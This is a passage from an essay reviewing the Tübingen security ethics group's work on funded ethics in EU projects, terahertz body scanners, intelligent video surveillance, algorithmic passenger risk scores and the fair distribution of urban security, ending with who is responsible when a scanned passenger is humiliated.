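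These questions only work if somebody is obliged to answer them. The opposition can insist on answers in a council debate, but there may be no debate in the routine that Bigo describes. The questions would then have to be part of the procedure by which an agency gets its money or its database.

### Who defines the problem in security research?

Research funding is one such procedure. Germany and the European Union both pay for civil security research, and whoever writes the calls for proposals influences which problems researchers treat as security problems. Leese, Lidén and Nikolova (2019), in *A Fool's Errand*, describe the usual participants in EU projects as academics, mostly from technical subjects, the security industry, and "end-users" such as police forces and border guards. Most projects look for "smart" solutions that companies might also sell. The list leaves out the travellers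 and residents whom the systems will monitor. It would be hard to argue in such a group that the problem needs no security technology. Ben Hayes, writing for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, criticised the EU program for its technical and military emphasis.

Ammicht Quinn's question about who defines a problem also applies to the funding programs, but neither the 2009 article nor her own chapter in the 2016 opinion attacks them directly. In the preface to the 2014 volume, she credits the German program, which paid for the THEBEN project on body scanners, with prompting new ideas and unusual combinations of knowledge because it linked technological and social research. The praise is reasonable, since a purely technical program would have had no place for ethicists. But she is also a beneficiary, since the federal research ministry funded five of the nine security ethics projects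 that IZEW lists on its English page.

The word "civil" also causes problems, and Ammicht Quinn and Michael Nagenborg devote a chapter of the 2014 volume to it. Many people are uneasy when the authorities use military technology at home, and security researchers sometimes cooperate with its manufacturers and with military institutions. Such cooperation conflicts with the civil clauses (*Zivilklauseln*) by which some German universities commit themselves to research for peaceful purposes. Ammicht Quinn and Nagenborg find the line between civil and military technology hard to draw, and ask that the debate not neglect borderline cases. A thermal camera, for instance, can help rescuers find a lost hiker or soldiers find a target. To keep its commitment, a university would have to ask who will buy the camera and what for, which its engineers may not know. *Defence Research in European Universities*,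 a paper from the League of European Research Universities, deals with defence and security-related research together and sets out the tensions without prescribing a solution.

Politicians also want advice from ethicists, for reasons that Ammicht Quinn considers varied and sometimes contradictory. She and Rampp remark that in uncertain times people call for ethics hoping to settle things before they need it. Ethicists can't offer the certainty people expect from experts, but they can question the aim as well as the means. In the subtitle of their chapter on policy advice, Ammicht Quinn and Jessica Heesen argue for a "social management of insecurity". On this view, an ethics of security should also unsettle people a little.

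### Do funded ethicists legitimise what they criticise?

The title of Lidén's 2017 conference paper, *Oiling the machinery of the European security industry*, expresses the suspicion that ethicists who criticize security systems end up helping to get them built. EU security projects must cover ethics, so a consortium that wants to build a surveillance system hires an ethicist. The ethicist raises objections, the engineers carry on much as before, and the consortium can say that it has dealt with ethics.

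Leese, Lidén and Nikolova have all done this job, and they describe a "dirty hands" dilemma. An ethicist who joins a project may reduce the harm but risks being co-opted, while one who stays away avoids that risk but has no influence on the design. They see an opportunity in joining, because partners usually turn to the ethicist first with questions about values, including what counts as a threat and what a solution should look like. *Putting critique to work* (2019), the journal article on which their post is based, also describes how pressures from politicians, companies, engineers and security professionals can reduce ethics to mere "ethics approval". They conclude that criticism from within is possible only under certain conditions.

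Three members of the Tübingen group have since described how they work. Gabel, Schobert and Krüger (2024), in *Research Ethics and Ethical Research*, distinguish four levels:

- formal standards, which researchers check with tick boxes
- ethical monitoring and advice throughout the project
- discussion of whether the planned technology or strategy is desirable
- discussion of the basic values at stake.

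They consider the tick boxes necessary but insufficient. In BuildERS, an EU project on disaster resilience that ran from 2019 to 2022, they had to fill in the form while applying for the money, when it was still difficult to foresee all the risks. They also recommend a joint assessment, because partners who assess their own work separately may judge similar activities differently. Most importantly, they want ethics to be research in its own right rather than a service to the other partners. The BuildERS researchers examined what "vulnerability" means and how the definition affects disaster planning, which is much closer to defining the problem than checking a consent form is.

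This is a good answer to the charge that funded ethics is only paperwork, but a weaker one to the charge of co-optation. BuildERS set out to help vulnerable people in disasters, an aim few ethicists would oppose, and Gabel and colleagues are reporting on their own project. A system for automated border surveillance would be a harder test, because the ethicist might conclude that nobody should build it.

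In *Doing and mediating critique*, Austin, Bellanova and Kaufmann (2019) defend a more companionable kind of criticism that moves away from denouncing positions the critic disagrees with. Engineers may well listen more readily to a colleague than to an accuser, but an ethicist on a fixed-term contract also has reasons to avoid conflict. I would trust the arrangement more if ethicists could publish their objections without the consortium's consent, and if funders kept a public record of the projects that partners changed or abandoned because of those objections.

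## What did the program do with scanners, cameras and city safety?

From October 2007 to December 2010, a few Tübingen ethicists worked alongside the engineers of five German projects developing body scanners. The federal research ministry funded both the ethicists and the engineers. *Terahertz-Detektionssysteme* (Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues, 2011), the final report of the ethicists' project THEBEN, calls this arrangement "ethics as a partner in technology design". In line with the center's general program, the ethicists were neither ordinary members of the engineering teams nor outside judges.

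### Body scanners

The scanners use terahertz waves, which have frequencies of 0.1 to 10 terahertz and wavelengths of 3 to 0.03 millimetres. These waves pass through clothing but not through water, so they stop at the skin. Metal, ceramics and plastics also block them. A passive scanner measures the radiation that already comes from the passenger, while an active one also illuminates the passenger with artificial waves. Either way, a computer can build an image of the body under the clothes and of anything worn on it, including a ceramic knife or plastic explosive that a metal detector would miss.

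A scanner that finds plastic explosive raises an ethical problem because the same physics also reveals breast prostheses, insulin ports, urine bags, nappies and stomas (artificial openings of the bowel, usually covered with a bag). A full image can also show that someone's body does not match the sex they present. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp object that none of this is relevant to security. A guard needs to know whether passengers are who they claim to be and whether they carry a weapon, but not what their bodies are like.

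When the European Commission moved to allow body scanners in October 2008, Germans called them "naked scanners", and within a month the EU had left the decision to its member states. After someone tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the German debate became much friendlier to the scanners, and more people used the neutral term "body scanner". Supporters could also point to software that replaces the image with a stick figure and marks only where the scanner has found something.

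Ammicht Quinn and Rampp see the stick figure as an example of how a technical choice can be a moral one. Two scanners may find the same knife, but only one shows a stranger the passenger's naked body. The THEBEN team warned, however, that the stick figure does not help everyone, because the software still flags whatever departs from an assumed normal body. A woman with a breast prosthesis gets a mark on the chest, and the guard, who can't see the cause, has to ask her or touch her. She may be worse off than before, since someone looking at the full image might have recognised the prosthesis and let her through.

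The University of Tübingen's *KRETA Flyer* summarizes the finding that scanners work with a socially produced norm of the body. KRETA, the follow-on project, ran from 2011 to 2014 and took people whose bodies depart from that norm as its starting point. While Hamburg airport was still testing scanners, IZEW's *Benachteiligung durch Körperscanner?* (2011) announced a workshop for September 2011 on the people scanners put at a disadvantage.

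Before THEBEN finished its practical guide for developers, Ammicht Quinn and Rampp had already listed in 2009 what they should examine afresh for each device:

- **Privacy:** Can they design it to collect and store less?
- **Place:** Is it meant for an airport, where people expect checks, or might somebody move it to an underground station or a demonstration?
- **Psychological cost:** Do the people it checks have any choice?
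- **Spread:** Whom does it affect without anyone intending it, and who should not own it?
- **Promises:** Does anyone claim that it makes people completely safe?

The point about place was practical, because ThruVision, a manufacturer of terahertz cameras, was already advertising them for "urban surveillance" as well as checkpoints. But the list of questions contains no threshold, so a developer could answer all of them honestly and still not know whether to stop. The THEBEN team also assumed the scanners would perform as intended. They concede that a less effective machine would change the weighing of goods, so their verdict depends on a benefit they did not measure.

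### Acceptance and acceptability

In a 2010 Gallup poll, 67 percent of Americans said they would not be uncomfortable going through a body scanner. The poll measured *Akzeptanz*, the German word for what people in fact put up with. Whether scanners deserve to be accepted is a question of *Akzeptabilität*, and answering it takes an argument. Andreas Wolkenstein, who co-wrote the THEBEN report, is the member of the group most associated with this distinction.

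Ammicht Quinn and colleagues say that ethics is not a tool for winning acceptance, and that advertisers are better at that. They want ethicists to bring out the moral questions behind a public conflict, and to examine how much of any existing acceptance comes from fear. The German debate over scanners suggests why. Between 2008 and 2010 the scanners became less revealing, which was a good reason to think better of them. But people had also just heard about a man with a bomb, and a poll can't separate the effects of the two.

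A majority also can't accept a scanner on behalf of a passenger with a stoma. *Intelligente Videoüberwachung* (Koch, Held and colleagues, 2015), a handbook on camera surveillance, therefore adds three conditions: people must know what they are agreeing to, minorities need protection, and those affected must take part in the decision.

Terahertz scanning is now routine at airports, according to Adlershof's *FBH entwickelt Terahertz-Linienscanner für Kunststoff-Bauteile*, a notice from a Berlin science park. Whether THEBEN improved the scanners is much less clear. The outcry over naked images gave manufacturers reason enough to develop the stick figure. *Completed Projects at the Research Focus Security Ethics*, the University of Tübingen group's own list, names no scanner or regulation that THEBEN changed.

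### Cameras that look for the unusual

The handbook came out of MuViT, a four-university project that worked from 2010 to 2013 alongside engineers who were teaching computers to interpret surveillance video. It discusses both whether and how to build such systems.

The software first evens out contrast and lighting, then picks out a few features, such as the parts of the picture that change. It calculates an object's path by finding the same object in successive frames. It may then classify some objects as people, classify their gestures, and use the gestures and paths to recognize activities such as a fight.

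Engineers can define what the software detects by writing rules or by training it on labelled examples, such as videos of aggressive behaviour. They can also leave out the labels and have it group events by statistical similarity, without defining danger. An "unusual" event is then one that differs from most of the data.

Someone who walks with a limp is unusual in this sense. Koch and colleagues warn that the system could treat people with walking disabilities as a security risk, and call any such groundless classification discrimination. They find closer surveillance of young men harder to judge in a place where young men commit a disproportionate share of the violence, because it still burdens individuals who have done nothing. They think software that could recognise punches might discriminate only through its errors. That seems a little optimistic, since the errors would probably affect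 particular people, such as those with involuntary movements.

The handbook also predicts that people will feel pressure to behave normally. Operators keep the details of their systems secret, so passers-by don't know what will trigger an alarm and may follow stricter rules than the software contains. The project's experiments support this only in part. People who were told that a room had intelligent cameras felt more stress at first than people under ordinary cameras and avoided the room more, but they got used to the cameras quickly. Surveillance alone did not seem to be enough to intimidate them, though preliminary results suggested that pointing out possible consequences might. Koch and colleagues, who report these results, add that once most people are used to the cameras, they may pay less attention to the few who keep setting off alarms.

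In the video chapter of the 2016 opinion, Ammicht Quinn and colleagues ask whether cameras prevent crime. They cite Welsh and Farrington, who compared about 40 studies and found a preventive effect only in car parks, where the owners had often improved the lighting as well.

The chapter's best argument against face recognition is that it would produce too many false alarms. About 300,000 people pass through Berlin's main station each day, so a system that wrongly flagged one percent of them would produce some 3,000 false alarms a day, more than any staff could handle. The chapter also says that 99 percent of the alarms would be correct, which is a mistake. If 100 wanted people came through and the system caught them all, only 100 of about 3,100 alarms, or roughly three percent, would be correct, which makes the case against the system much stronger.

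Koch and colleagues find the technology easier to justify in a high-security area, where people know what is expected of them, than on a market square, and they think it can be useful for workplace safety. They recommend that planners involve the people under surveillance early, print a contact on the warning signs, and disclose how the software works to a data protection officer or another independent body. They prefer social programs if these would reduce crime as much for similar effort.

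In 2015 no German authority used such cameras in public, and Koch and colleagues thought the law would probably not allow it. Police in Mannheim have since tested software from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB that directs officers' attention to scenes that may be relevant to them. Its developers say it also improves privacy. The police laws of the German states largely determine where such software is allowed. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban doesn't cover software that detects punches without identifying anyone, so as of late 2026 the ban does little to address the main concern in the handbook, which is who decides what counts as normal movement.

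There is no evidence that the handbook influenced the AI Act or the Mannheim trial, although the group had a possible channel for influence. From 2014 to 2017 it worked for the same Fraunhofer institute on MUSKAT, a camera system for finding suspects in crowds, and Marco Krüger wrote an ethical assessment of the system.

### Passengers as risk scores

A traditional checkpoint decides whether people may enter by testing what they have (a pass), what they know (a password) or who they are (a fingerprint). In 2009, Ammicht Quinn and Rampp noticed that newer security technology was beginning to assess the person. Their example was a lie detector that works at a distance. It measures people's reactions to a question or picture to infer what they intend, possibly without their knowledge.

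"Smart" airport security makes such assessments from data. In 2015, Krüger, Ammicht Quinn and three colleagues studied it in the SmartSec project. According to the University of Tübingen, they were interested in a new level of possible discrimination, and in whether people can defend their rights by challenging a decision based on an algorithm.

In a simple version, a computer combines a passenger's booking, payment and earlier journeys and compares them with patterns in many other people's records. A low score sends her to the fast lane and a high one to a search. The score isn't objective knowledge about her, although it looks like a measurement. Koch and colleagues point out that in video analysis, people choose the features, the algorithm and the definition of "similar" even when the software finds its own categories, and the same is true here. A high score shows that her records resemble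 certain other records, not that she is planning anything, and attackers are so rare that there are few real cases to learn from.

The categories also don't have to match any named group. Someone stopped because of her religion can recognise what has happened and find others with the same experience, but someone stopped because she paid late, flew one way and changed her seat probably can't. To challenge the decision, she would have to learn that an algorithm was involved and then find someone who can explain it. If the system adapts itself, even the staff may not know why an alarm went off.

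Defenders of such systems can reply that sorting passengers spares most of them a search and reduces the influence of guards' prejudices. Random searches would eliminate that influence and spread the burden evenly, but they would ignore any real information in the data. The university's description of SmartSec mentions no airport that changed its procedures as a result.

### Sharing out security in a city

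Cities have to decide where to send patrols, install lights and spend money. The VERSS project (2014–2017) studied how they can do this fairly. Ammicht Quinn, Bescherer and colleagues wrote its guidelines for city officials, police and social workers, *Leitlinien für eine gerechte Verteilung von Sicherheit in der Stadt* (dated 2016 in the imprint, though the text mentions an attack of April 2017). They name four problems, which are easiest to understand through one of their own cases, in which people demand more cameras after an assault in an underground station.

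To address recognition, the council first has to ask whose need for security it is considering. Commuters and shopkeepers will make themselves heard, but the people who voice fear most loudly aren't always in the most danger. Homeless people who sleep in the station also have a claim to security, and to not being treated as a risk themselves.

Treating everyone the same can be unfair. If the council installs emergency intercoms along with the cameras, the intercoms will be useless to a passenger who can't hear or speak.

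**Consequences.** The cameras would film every passenger and might drive homeless people elsewhere, while the assaults might simply move to another station.

**Transparency.** The council should give reasons for its decision, especially to those whose wishes it turned down, and later check whether the cameras worked.

A council that took this seriously would probably start with better lighting or a limited trial. But the guidelines don't quite settle the matter. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues say that filming all passengers indiscriminately violates the principle of proportionality, yet they also ask officials to weigh case by case how much the cameras help solve crimes, which would be pointless if the filming is disproportionate anyway.

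Their model of good practice is Nauener Platz, a square in Berlin that many residents avoided. Before rebuilding it, the planners consulted more than 200 local people, including some who stayed away, and tried to respect the drinkers and teenagers already there. The authors describe the result as a pleasant square with room for many uses, but give no crime figures. The work was finished in 2009, five years before VERSS began, so it can't be a result of the guidelines.

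They also want cities to pay more attention to violence at home, and say that more than 127,000 of about 213,000 recorded victims of violent crime in 2015 were victims of their partners. The comparison is unreliable because the first figure includes stalking, threats and simple assault, which the German police don't count as violent crime. Cities may well neglect violence at home, but these numbers don't show by how much.

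Researchers from the university in Wuppertal took part in the project, and the city has put the guidelines on its website. There is no evidence that Wuppertal or any other city changed a policy because of them.

### Who answers for a humiliated passenger?

A man with a stoma walks through a scanner. A mark appears on the abdomen of the stick figure on the screen, and a guard tells him, in front of the queue, to lift his shirt. The guard is following instructions. The scanner has detected something under his clothing, as its engineers designed it to do. The airport bought a device that the authorities had approved.

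Koch and colleagues rule out blaming the machine, since only something that understands moral arguments and can act on them could be morally responsible. They separate liability from moral responsibility. A company can be liable, and lawmakers should settle in advance which company that is. But even if the man receives compensation, the next passenger with a stoma may still have to lift his shirt. In their view, moral responsibility is supposed to change what happens next, so it has to rest with individuals who can make a difference. The guard could offer a private room, and an official could refuse to buy scanners that nobody has tested on people with stomas. Someone who can't change anything alone may still have a duty to try, in the hope that others will join.

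Ammicht Quinn and Rampp pay more attention to institutions. They think people can hold an institution to account, though they don't regard it as a moral agent. They also ask what conditions individuals need to act morally. Even a kind guard with a long queue and no private room has little chance of treating the man decently.

They also want to know how power is assigned, so it makes sense to examine how people talk about responsibility. People are often assured that a human makes the final decision. In the 2016 opinion, Ammicht Quinn and colleagues doubt that this means much with automated cameras, because staff who have to react quickly will follow up every alarm. The assurance then shifts the blame to the person with the least control over the system.

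The guard who works with a scanner may know most about its faults. The VERSS guidelines call for institutions where employees can report mistakes without fear. They quote a rescue worker who said that colleagues consider who can safely speak up, because someone could lose their job for criticizing. A guard who sees the scanner stop the same kinds of passengers every day may weigh the same risk before reporting it.
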